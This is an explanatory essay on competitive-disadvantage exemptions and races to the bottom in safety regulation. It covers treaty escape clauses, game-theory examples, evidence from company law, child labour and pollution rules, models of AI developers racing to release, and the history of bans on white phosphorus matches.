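# Competitive-disadvantage exemptions and the race to the bottom in safety regulation

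## What a competitive-disadvantage exemption is

A competitive-disadvantage exemption lifts or lowers a standard for the parties it binds because their rivals face a lighter one. Since the early twentieth century, governments have written such clauses into labour treaties, pesticide bans, carbon markets and bank regulation. OpenAI included one in its policy for its own AI models in April 2025, when it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It has since begun to rewrite that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Defenders of these exemptions say that few parties would accept a strict rule without one. Critics reply that the exemption lets the laxest competitor determine how strict the rule is.

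Competitive-disadvantage exemptions differ from other exceptions to a rule in their trigger, the event or finding that brings an exemption into effect. A hardship waiver depends on the applicant's own circumstances. For example, a small foundry that cannot afford a filter gets two more years to install it, whatever its competitors are doing. A general emergency exception depends on a crisis. Several human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights during a national emergency. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules of world trade, has a national security exception. In *The Twin GATT Exceptions*, Pelc (2016) thinks it may be the broadest and least constrained exception of its kind.

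Another GATT provision is closer to a competitive-disadvantage exemption because it deals with injury from foreign competitors. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes Article XIX, which let a country temporarily raise trade barriers when unforeseen developments brought in imports that seriously injured its own producers. But the country did not have to show that its foreign competitors faced lighter rules at home. They could have faced stricter rules and simply been better at making the product.

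### The forms it takes

The simplest form is an exemption from a rule already in force, such as the one in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but any of them could exceed the caps if it judged that new warships built by a country other than these three materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then exceed their own caps in proportion.

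A postponement delays the date a standard takes effect without changing its text. Bank supervisors have postponed capital rules, citing delays in other countries. Postponements are easy to agree to, and to repeat, because nobody has to defend a weaker standard in public.

Compensation leaves the rule in place, and the government makes up firms' losses in money or in kind. The European Union, for example, gives free carbon permits to industries with competitors abroad. In theory, this is better than an exemption because firms can sell the permits they don't need, so they still have a reason to cut emissions.

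Some laws take effect only after other jurisdictions pass similar ones. Connecticut passed a law in 2013 to label genetically engineered food. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of *An Act Concerning Genetically Engineered Food* (2013), it would take effect only after four other states had enacted similar laws. One of them had to border Connecticut, and those in the north-east had to have a combined population of more than 20 million. BIO (2013), the biotechnology industry's trade association, read this as an admission by legislators that the law would hurt the state's economy. Maine adopted the same condition. Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* calculated that the north-east had fewer than 11 million people without New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, so the laws might lie dormant for decades. Treaties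 use the same device, called conditional ratification, in which a state's acceptance takes effect only when other named states have also accepted.

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that binds only if, or only while, rivals do something comparable. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* described one in February 2026, when Anthropic said it would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

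An ordinary exemption leaves the rule binding until somebody shows that the trigger has occurred, while under conditional entry into force the rule takes effect only once somebody shows this. The difference matters a good deal because it is often unclear what rivals are doing, and in unclear cases the default applies.

### Why anyone wants one

Safety rules exist largely because of externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. A factory that doesn't fit a smoke filter saves money, while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Requiring the filter solves this problem if the rule covers everyone who might make the same goods. Otherwise, customers may switch to factories outside the rule, which then produce more smoke. Leakage is this movement of a harmful activity to places or firms the rule doesn't cover, and it cancels part of the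 rule's benefit. If a rule removes 100 tonnes of smoke at home but causes 30 extra tonnes abroad, leakage is 30 per cent. Leakage can exceed 100 per cent when the factories outside the rule are much dirtier, and the rule then increases total smoke.

Industries that complain of leakage usually ask for a level playing field, meaning that competing firms bear comparable regulatory costs. Strict or lax rules can achieve this, since the field is level whether every firm installs smoke filters or none does. A government can level up, for example by charging importers for the smoke emitted in making their goods, or level down by granting an exemption. Levelling down is usually easier because it doesn't cause disputes with other countries.

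The two main arguments for exemption concern fairness and consequences. The first is that no firm should go under for obeying a rule while a competitor prospers without it. The second is that if the harm will happen anyway, the safeguard is a burden that protects nobody. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on the second argument, because a rival's unguarded model could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

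Ruin and futility call for different evidence and different remedies, so they should be kept separate, though people tend to confuse them. A firm that claims ruin has to show lost sales, and money would make up for those without anyone dropping a safeguard. A firm that claims futility has to show that its own contribution to the harm would be close to nothing, whatever its finances. A very profitable firm can therefore claim futility in good faith, while a firm about to close may have no such claim because its safeguard saves lives every week.

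### Two firms and a safeguard

An example with invented numbers shows when such a clause protects a safeguard and when it only excuses the lack of one. Two firms each earn 10 a year. A safeguard costs 2. A firm without the safeguard takes 3 from a rival that has it, because its product is cheaper or reaches the market sooner. Each firm without the safeguard also causes harm worth 2 to itself and 2 to its rival. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the rival's second.

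| | Rival guards | Rival does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm guards | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| Firm does not guard | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

When both firms use the safeguard, each ends with 10 − 2 = 8. A firm that drops the safeguard alone gets 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 and leaves its rival with 10 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 3. When neither uses it, each suffers harm from both and ends with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A firm therefore earns 3 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and get 6 each, when they could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an agreement that each side has reason to break.

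The outcome can change if the two firms face this choice every year. Suppose each announces that it will guard unless the other stops, in which case it will stop for good. Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, so that a payoff two years off counts for *w*². A firm that cheats gains 3 now and loses 2 in every later year, and those losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. If that is at least 3, which requires *w* to be 0.6 or more, cheating brings no net gain, so both firms keep guarding and neither uses the clause that lets it stop. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, prove the general version for two countries in a trade agreement. Co-operation holds when *w* exceeds *B*/(*P* − *N* + *B*), where *B* is the largest gain from cheating, *P* the payoff when both co-operate and *N* the payoff when neither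 does. Here that is 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6.

That assumes each firm can see what the other is doing. If *w* = 0.9, co-operating for ever is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, and breakdown, in which both firms have stopped, is worth 60. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a false alarm, in which one firm wrongly concludes that the other has stopped and the safeguards end for good, the value *V* of co-operating satisfies *V* = 8 + 0.9 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 60), so *V* is about 74. False alarms therefore remove nearly a third of co-operation's advantage of 20 over breakdown. After fourteen years, a false alarm is more likely than not to have ended the safeguards.

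If the rival instead never guards, perhaps because it operates in a country without the rule or doesn't care, the clause takes effect at once. The firm's payoff rises from 3 to 6 and the rival's falls from 11 to 6, so their combined payoff falls from 14 to 12. Total harm doubles from 4 to 8. Because the threat of using the clause would never change this rival's behavior, the clause only provides relief for the firm that uses it.

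The one exception to that conclusion is the case the futility argument describes, where the rival's product already does all the possible harm and anyone who wanted the recipe for the poison has it. The firm's own lapse then adds no harm, its payoff rises from 3 to 8, and its safeguard had been a waste of 2. If only some of the harm the firm would do was going to happen anyway, the exemption leaves the two firms together better off only when that share is more than half. The firm itself prefers the exemption whatever the share, which is a decent reason not to let it measure it. The example also assumes that the firms suffer the harm themselves, whereas in most real cases a large part of it falls on other people.

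### Exits that hold a deal together

Political scientists who study treaties have a theory of why an escape clause can strengthen an agreement. Rosendorff and Milner define an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend the concessions it negotiated without violating the agreement. They argue that governments that want lower tariffs still include permission to raise them because they cannot foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection in a bad year. Under a rigid agreement, a bad year leads to a breach and then retaliation, which may end the agreement. With an escape clause, the government accepts a visible penalty, suspends its concessions for a while and then resumes them. Its partners tolerate this because they may want to do the same one day.

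Whether the clause works depends on the size of the fee. In the model, a government compares what it would gain by breaking the rule this year with *k*, the cost of using the clause. It keeps the rule if the gain is smaller than *k*, and otherwise pays and escapes, provided that *k* is below a ceiling *K*. At that ceiling, paying and returning is no better than leaving for good. The two firms can stand in for the governments. Each gains 3 by dropping its safeguards in an ordinary year, and at *w* = 0.9 the ceiling is about 0.9 × (80 − 60) = 18. With a fee of 2, both would pay every year and the safeguards would be gone. A fee of 4 keeps both firms guarding in ordinary years and lets one of them stop when its gain jumps, for example to 7. Nobody would pay a fee of 20, and a firm under enough pressure would leave the deal instead. The arrangement needs no police, because a country that wants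 its partners to believe it will come back has its own reason to pay. The institution only has to check the payment and tell the others.

Judging by the model's structure, I think this carries over only partly to competitive disadvantage, because the pressure in the model is domestic.

Someone else's conduct triggers a competitive-disadvantage exemption. In Rosendorff and Milner's game, however, players respond to another player's breach by punishing it, not by using an escape clause. The theory therefore supports escape clauses that put some burden on whoever uses them, but it doesn't show that a rival's laxity is a good reason to allow one.

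The trade record also suggests that countries face a smaller penalty for an exit when they blame a rival. A country that used Article XIX owed its partners compensation, while one that brought an antidumping complaint, alleging that foreign firms were selling below fair value, owed none. Helfer reports that governments invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Rosendorff and Milner, writing in 2001, put the worldwide use of antidumping clauses since 1970 at over two thousand. The periods and legal tests differ, but the gap is about what the theory predicts when one exit carries a smaller penalty.

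Helfer writes that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX dwindled until they played a trivial role. Members of the trade regime instead came to require a government to show that its circumstances met stated criteria. Other members could challenge that claim before the World Trade Organization (WTO), as they did over American steel tariffs in 2002.

Pelc (2016), in *The Great Recession and Beyond*, found that the loosest exceptions in history mostly fell into disuse, contrary to the fear of overuse. Governments avoided the GATT's security exception even when this led to a finding against them, and Pelc infers that they value the constraints on an excuse. But the United States later defended its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs under the same exception, so the earlier restraint may have owed more to habit than to design. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*,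 found escape clauses in 19 per cent of a sample of international agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent, and argues that conditions such as notice periods and approval requirements keep them from being used opportunistically.

### Six questions to ask of any clause

1. What triggers it? A rival's published law is easy to check, its actual conduct is harder, and a forecast of lost business is anybody's guess. The trigger should also be something that might not happen. If some competitor somewhere has always been lax, the exit stands open from the first day.

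2. Who decides? Under the London Naval Treaty each government judged its own case. Connecticut's labelling law, as Connecticut General Statutes' *Mandatory labeling of genetically-engineered food, seed or seed stock* (2016) records, left the finding to the state's Commissioner of Consumer Protection. An outside judge can also close an exit almost entirely: Rangel, in *WTO General Exceptions*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts two successes in 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions.

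3. On what evidence? Lost sales bear on a plea of ruin, and a plea of futility needs an estimate of how much harm the exempted party would add. Either way somebody has to find out what the rival is really doing, and a rival that keeps its safeguards secret looks much like one that has none.

4. What floor remains? The floor is the minimum standard that still applies after a party has used the exemption. It can be a fixed level, or it can be relative, like OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival in question. A relative floor sinks with the rival.

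5. When does it expire? In the two-firm example, a suspension that ends after three years still makes cheating unprofitable at a weight of 0.9, and it lifts the value of co-operation under false alarms from about 74 to about 78. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study a related device, a waiting period before a government may use an escape clause again, and find that it can leave governments better off. Renegotiation at a set date, the subject of *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), lets the parties revise the bargain once they know how its gains have fallen.

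6. What does using it cost? The price can be money, a concession elsewhere, or a public explanation, and a public explanation only costs something if there is an audience able to punish a bad one. Helfer describes research on governments that suspended rights under human rights treaties between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts generally announced which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weak courts and secure leaders mostly gave no such information, and kept the suspensions going for years on end.

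## Do governments and firms race to the bottom?

Anyone who asks for a competitive-disadvantage exemption relies on the theory of a race to the bottom, in which business moves to wherever the rule is lighter, the government that loses the business loosens its own rule, and other governments then loosen theirs. If firms stay put, or governments ignore one another, standards may still be low, but competition isn't the reason.

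### Selling company charters

The idea of a race to the bottom entered American law through a lawsuit over a tax on chain stores. In 1931 Florida began charging shops a yearly licence fee that rose with the size of the chain. The owner of a single shop paid $5, while the owner of 100 shops in several counties paid an average of $33.65 per shop. Thirteen corporations sued, and in 1933 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the fee that rose when a chain crossed a county line.

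Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), argued that Florida could charge corporations for trading within its borders because it did not have to let them trade there at all. He also argued that states had stopped keeping corporations small and closely supervised because a few lesser states had stripped the safeguards from their laws to sell charters, the documents that legally create companies. The big industrial states had followed to avoid losing both the revenue and the control. Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity."

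New Jersey led the trade in corporate charters in the 1890s. When it tightened its law in 1913, companies went to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, looser law. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware's dependence on charter revenue had led it to favour managers over shareholders. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards for all companies.

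Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had ignored share prices. Suppose Delaware law let managers take 5 per cent of a company's value for themselves. Investors would then pay about 5 per cent less for its shares, so the company would find it more expensive to raise money, and a rival could buy it cheaply and sack the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked. Ahdieh (2012) presents this "race to the top" and Cary's thesis as the two opposing positions in the debate. The economic reasoning in *Judging Close Corporations* is that shareholders own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so a law that maximises the value of their shares also maximises the company's value.

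Both sides assumed that the states were competing hard, which is doubtful. Most companies that don't choose Delaware stay incorporated in the state where they have their headquarters. *Delaware's Competition* (Roe 2003) argues that Delaware's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. On this account, the federal government, rather than any rival state, limits how lax Delaware can be.

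In January 2024, though, a Delaware judge voided Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Tesla then moved its incorporation to Texas, and other companies considered leaving Delaware. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' ability to challenge deals with controlling owners. This follows the sequence Brandeis described, in which companies leave and the state then loosens its rules, although supporters of the change say it restored predictability that investors also value.

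Winter's argument applies less well to safety rules. If it works, that is because the investors exposed to a lax law also set the share price, so they can pay less for the shares. People living downwind of a factory aren't compensated for its smoke in this way.

### Child labour and the states that could not act alone

Child labour was the classic American example of a harm prolonged by competition between states. The 1900 census counted about 1.75 million working children aged ten to fifteen, roughly 18 per cent of the age group. By 1918 every state had some child labour law, but North Carolina still let children work in its mills at twelve. When reformers in stricter states wanted to go further, opponents objected that the mills would move south.

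Congress tried to remove that objection with the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. The Act regulated interstate trade rather than factories, barring goods from any factory that employed children under fourteen, or that worked fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds for more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night. A father in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued because his two sons would have lost their work in a cotton mill. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four.

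The government had argued that states with good laws needed protection from states with bad ones. Justice William Day answered that Congress had no power to equalise the conditions of competition between states, and that cotton goods were harmless regardless of who had made them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a state is no longer free to do as it likes once it sends its goods across its borders.

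Congress then taxed the profits of firms that used child labour at 10 per cent, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. A lasting ban came with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which barred interstate trade in goods from workplaces with "oppressive" child labour and set a minimum wage and maximum hours. Its opening section describes low labour standards as an unfair method of competition. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*.

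State laws on child labour had mostly been tightening since the 1880s, at very different speeds. Competition probably slowed the strict states more than it pushed any state to repeal a law. That is a weaker effect than a race to the bottom, though it still matters a great deal to a child who goes into a mill two years earlier than she otherwise would. Carolyn Moehling's 1999 study of census records found that state minimum-age limits explained little of the fall in child labour at the start of the twentieth century, which is a reason to doubt how much the laws did in either direction.

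Federal minimum standards still limit the effect of looser state laws. In 2023 Iowa allowed fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds to work six hours on a school day and until nine at night. Federal rules allow only three hours and, for most of the year, require work to end by seven. The Department of Labor warned that parts of the law conflicted with the federal standard, which employers still had to obey. The law's supporters mainly cited a shortage of workers and rarely mentioned losing employers to Missouri. States with the same labour shortage can loosen a standard within a few years of each other without competing for employers.

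### When competition gives the right standard

Economists had meanwhile argued that competition between governments is healthy. In 1956 Charles Tiebout described households that choose among many towns and settle where the mix of taxes and services suits them best, so towns that waste money lose residents.

Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended this to pollution and investment in 1988. In their model, many small towns compete for capital that can move freely, while workers cannot move. Let *k* be the capital per worker in a town, *a* the pollution it allows per worker, *f*(*k*, *a*) the output per worker, and *r* what capital can earn elsewhere. The town may tax capital at a rate *t* and return the revenue to residents. Income per resident from production is then *f*(*k*, *a*) − *rk*, and capital flows in until its marginal product equals *r* + *t*. Allowing one more unit of pollution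 raises that income by the output the pollution directly adds, plus *t* times the extra capital that arrives.

If *t* is zero, the second part is also zero. Residents then weigh the extra output against what clean air is worth to them, as a wise national planner would. They gain nothing further from attracting a factory, because a factory that pays no tax earns its owners the going return and leaves the town no surplus.

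The result reverses if the town has to tax capital. Suppose allowing more smoke directly adds 100 to each resident's income, while residents value the lost clean air at 120. Without a tax, they refuse. With a tax, a new plant might bring in another 30 per resident in revenue, raising the gain to 130, so the town allows the smoke. But every other town makes the same calculation, and the total amount of capital is fixed. No town gets the new plant, and each resident ends up 20 worse off. This is a true race to the bottom, caused by a tax unrelated to pollution.

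Richard Revesz brought the model to lawyers in 1992, in an article that attacked the main justification for federal environmental law. He accepted that the federal government should act when pollution crosses state lines, but denied that competition for industry was a reason in itself. He also argued that if Congress fixes pollution standards, states can still compete for factories by cutting taxes or being lenient on worker safety, so preventing a race to the bottom would require federal control of nearly everything.

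Oates and Schwab's result depends on demanding conditions, which they stated themselves. No town may be large enough to affect the return on capital, pollution must stay where it is made, residents must want roughly the same things, and officials must act for residents rather than for a bigger budget. Kirsten Engel's 1997 reply to Revesz mostly argued that real states fit these conditions badly. A large employer can bargain with several states at once, and officials who know little about its costs tend to believe its threats to leave. Studies of where firms settle often found that pollution rules mattered much less than wages or access to markets. If so, states were giving up clean air to prevent departures that weren't going to happen, which efficient-market accounts don't explain. Daniel Esty stressed spillovers between states and the lack of scientists at small agencies to work out a good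 standard.

Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and the limits spread. He called this the California effect. Carmakers could not afford to give up so large a market, and once they had paid to meet its rule, they preferred that their competitors everywhere have to meet it too. From 1977 federal law let other states adopt California's standards, and more than a dozen did. The effect depends on federal permission, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled federal approval for three of California's vehicle rules.

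Whether governments and firms race to the bottom also depends on the kind of rule. A car sold in Los Angeles must meet California's limit wherever it was built, so the rule puts no carmaker at a disadvantage in that market. A rule about how a factory operates binds only factories inside the border, and buyers can't tell by looking at a shirt whether a twelve-year-old sewed it. Firms ask for competitive-disadvantage exemptions from process rules like these, and strict governments have the most trouble getting other governments to adopt similar ones.

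### What the data show

The first step of the sequence happens, at least within one country. Michael Greenstone's 2002 study compared American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter rules, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987 the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others. Some of those jobs had only moved a few miles, so the national loss was smaller, but a county official would see the same loss either way.

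The second step, governments responding to one another, is harder to establish. Researchers usually regress one state's strictness on the average strictness of its competitors. A positive coefficient shows that states move together, but they would also do so in a race to the top. A race to the bottom requires states to loosen their rules when they are stricter than their competitors and do nothing when they are laxer. States may also move together because the same recession hit all of them, so the researcher has to find something that directly changed only the competitors' rules.

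Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) studied what industry in each American state spent on pollution control from 1977 to 1994, adjusted for the state's mix of industries. They found clear signs that states responded to their neighbours, mainly by becoming stricter when those neighbours were already strict. Lax neighbours had little influence.

Neal Woods (2006) found the opposite asymmetry in the regulation of surface coal mining. Under a 1977 federal law, states enforce national rules, so the standards are the same everywhere but enforcement varies. States that enforced the rules more strictly than competing states eased off, but laxer states did not become stricter. Coal mining is close to the worst case for a strict regulator because coal is bulky and uniform, and mines on either side of a state line are a short distance apart.

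David Konisky (2007) examined state enforcement of three federal programmes, on air, water and hazardous waste, between 1985 and 2000. States responded to the states they competed with for investment, but they did so whether their own effort was above or below their rivals', so they were competing but not racing to the bottom. Since Konisky and Woods both studied enforcement, their results probably differ because they covered different industries. Konisky's three programmes cover most of manufacturing, so his results average in many factories that were never going to move.

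The best-known cross-country test is Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati's 2013 study of labour rights in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When other countries' labour standards fell, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for labour practices than for labour laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. This is the most direct evidence that laxer enforcement is more common than laxer law, because most of the American studies can't compare the two. Federal law sets the same rules across states, so only enforcement can vary. The finding is plausible, since a government can leave inspectors' posts unfilled without the debate and vote needed to repeal a law.

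In 2016, Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux reviewed the research on labour, the environment, company law and finance, and found few clear cases of governments racing to loosen or tighten regulation. Moving is expensive for firms, regulation is one cost among many, and domestic groups with something to lose often block changes in either direction. Competition could still do harm, because the datasets don't include strict rules that governments never proposed for fear of losing investment. The child-labour record suggests that these missing rules may account for most of the damage.

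### When an AI race becomes a race to the bottom

Firms are better placed to race than governments. They can see a rival's product the day it appears, they can act without a legislature, and they lose customers within weeks. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two AI developers that decide when to release.

Each of two AI companies has a system that is unsafe with probability *λ*. Each can release its system now or spend one period testing it privately. A firm with a safe system and no competitor in the market earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. The firm then pays a liability *L* and withdraws the system, and society suffers a harm *D* that may be much larger than *L*. Testing never wrongly identifies a safe system as unsafe, and it detects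 an unsafe one with probability *β*. The two systems' risks are correlated because AI companies build on similar methods. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom as both firms releasing at once when their joint profits would be highest if both waited. In such a race, the firms release too early even if only their own profits count.

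A numerical example shows the trap. Suppose each system has a 52 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the liability equals one period's profit. Suppose also that tests catch every flaw, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, an early firm keeps 60 per cent of the market, and both periods count equally. The model then gives these expected profits, with the firm's listed first and the rival's second.

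| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.240, 0.240 | 0.192, 0.248 |
| Firm releases now | 0.248, 0.192 | 0.220, 0.220 |

As in the two-firm example, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms release and earn less than if they had waited. They lose only 0.04 between them, but the public faces a 52 per cent chance of a catastrophe. It would have faced no risk if both had waited for the test results.

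The result depends on the advantage of going first and, less obviously, on the similarity between the systems. An early lead matters only if both products survive to compete for the same customers, which is more likely when the systems tend to be both safe or both unsafe. With the numbers above, a full race begins once the early firm can expect to keep about 58 per cent of the market. If the two risks were independent, the threshold would be about 67 per cent.

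Below those thresholds, two outcomes are stable within a certain range. If each firm expects the other to wait, both wait, and if each expects the other to release, both release. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of circumstances in which firms race. This result depends on an assumption about liability. Two firms that release together each serve half of the market, so each bears half of the expected loss and has less reason to wait if the other releases. That seems reasonable for faulty medical advice, where harm grows with the number of users. It is much less reasonable for a model that helps someone make a weapon, where one firm's release may be enough to cause the harm.

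This distinction affects whether competitor-contingent commitments work. In the band with two outcomes, a firm that promises to wait as long as its rival waits would want to do so anyway, and the promise may be enough to make each firm expect the other to wait. In a full race, the same promise is worthless unless someone can enforce it or the firms interact often enough to punish cheating.

Competition can also make firms too slow. When tests are poor and the two systems are very alike, each firm can learn about its own system from a rival's release, so each would rather the other went first. Choi and colleagues illustrate both problems by setting the liability equal to one period's profit and weighting the two periods equally. If an early firm keeps 75 per cent of the market, a race to the bottom is possible when the chance that a system is unsafe lies between 50 and 60 per cent. From 60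 to about 73 per cent, firms may release early less often than would maximise their joint profit, and above that nobody releases early. Each range describes what can happen for some combinations of test quality and similarity.

Liability should equal the social harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay a third of the harm. This rule aligns the firms' joint interest with the public's, though it assumes a firm can afford to pay. It doesn't stop the race, which comes from each firm's wish to get ahead of the other. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest measures that shrink the first-mover advantage or make systems less alike, such as public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and access to computing power for academics. They see a case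 for direct regulation of risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, where these measures fall short.

The model assumes, in the firms' favor, that a dangerous system can be withdrawn after one period and does no harm after that. The two firms are identical, and each can choose only when to release its system, not whether to spend money making it safer.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how much firms invest in safety, which the Toulouse model leaves out. Their firms are partners in a supply chain rather than rivals. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital's record-keeping. Each can add to the product's safety and performance, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for safety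 and performance, and the two firms split the revenue. Before either firm invests, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, or both.

In the simplest version, the firms share revenue equally, and a unit of safety earns as much as a unit of performance. With no regulation, the developer adds 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches the market with 0.5 units.

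Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, and asks nothing of the developer. The product already exceeds this standard, but the rule lets the developer stop adding safety, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. Each further unit of safety is now more expensive for the specialist, so it raises safety to 0.4 and stops. The product is a fifth less safe than it would have been without the rule.

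A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer does better to carry on as before. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the rule backfires. Above 0.5, the developer still leaves the work to the specialist, but the product has to be safer than it was. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, there is a range of floors that backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both qualities without regulation. The range remained when the firms could renegotiate how they split the revenue. A rule on the developer alone never backfires.

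Regulating both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. Neither firm would do this much on its own, because each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the extra revenue. They would need a rule to enforce an agreement, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it promised. This is a strong argument for firms to ask for regulation, but it holds only if the regulator sets the floors well.

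Laufer compares the mechanism to food inspection in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). If restaurants must check every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own controls. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also has only one developer and one specialist in each market, and Laufer and colleagues leave open what competition at either level would change. A developer whose customers can buy from someone else might keep doing some safety work for fear of losing them.

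The result implies that weakening a rule through an exemption can leave a product less safe than repealing the rule would. Suppose a rule requires specialists to deliver safety of 0.6, and the product meets it. The specialists complain that foreign competitors face a lighter standard, and the government lowers the floor to 0.4. Safety then falls to 0.4, whereas repeal would have lowered it only to 0.5.

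## White phosphorus matches and the eight-hour day: labour treaties that depended on rivals

Fear of foreign rivals shaped the first international treaties on factory work. In 1905 European governments drafted a ban on white phosphorus in matches that would have bound nobody until Japan accepted it. A year later they dropped that condition and seven of them signed. Most of the big match-making countries had joined by the mid-1920s. In 1919 the new International Labour Organisation (ILO) adopted a convention on the eight-hour day with no such condition, but several governments ratified it on the understanding that it would bind them only once Britain and Germany had ratified too, which neither ever did.

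### Phossy jaw

A nineteenth-century match would light on a wall or the sole of a boot because its head contained white phosphorus, which is poisonous. John Andrews, who investigated the trade for the US Bureau of Labor (1910), described how the people who mixed the paste, dipped the splints and packed the boxes breathed the fumes and carried specks of phosphorus to their mouths on their fingers. The poison usually entered through a decayed tooth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly died. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw. Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw. Thomas Oliver, a doctor who had studied the trade for the British government, put the recovery rate at 80 per cent.

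Governments first tried to make the work safer by requiring fans, overalls, mouthwash and regular visits from a dentist, and some limited the phosphorus in the paste. Cases became rarer but didn't stop. Sweden, whose factories were among the most advanced in the world, had 17 between 1902 and 1906. German inspectors complained that employers, doctors and the patients themselves hid cases. Finland banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872 and Denmark followed in 1874. Andrews reported in 1910 that neither had seen a case since.

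A ban on white phosphorus was hard to sustain without a good substitute. Safety matches contained none, but they lit only on the box, and many customers wanted a match that struck anywhere. Switzerland banned white phosphorus in 1881 and gave up a year later because the matches its factories could make without it were so bad. In France, matches were a state monopoly, so the state paid for its poisoned workers out of its match profits, while private match-makers elsewhere could leave much of that cost to their workers. The French state set experts to look for a replacement, and in the 1890s they found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which struck anywhere and didn't rot jaws. France banned white phosphorus matches in 1897.

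### Why no one wanted to go first

The new match cost slightly more, and that was enough to stop a firm from switching to it alone. The president of an American company that had sold it put the extra cost at under 5 per cent. His company had made thousands of boxes a few years earlier, but the public didn't ask for them, and it went back to white phosphorus. One factory superintendent was sorry to see the harmless match go, because he had liked making a match that a baby could suck and survive.

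Countries reasoned in the same way. Belgium's public health council proposed a ban in 1880, but commercial interests defeated it. By 1895 Belgian manufacturers were so tired of the safety regulations that they wanted a ban themselves, as soon as other countries did the same. Leading match-makers in Austria-Hungary also wanted to stop using white phosphorus, but feared foreign competitors, especially in Japan. In Sweden the lower chamber of parliament voted in 1897 to prohibit the import, export and sale of white phosphorus matches. The upper chamber refused, mainly because it thought there was no good substitute yet and that a ban without an international agreement would cripple exports.

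Sweden banned white phosphorus matches at home but let factories make them for export. This was a clear example of a competitive-disadvantage exemption, and the workers who made the exported matches still faced the same danger. These workers were fewer than a tenth of the 5,678 people in Swedish match factories in 1905.

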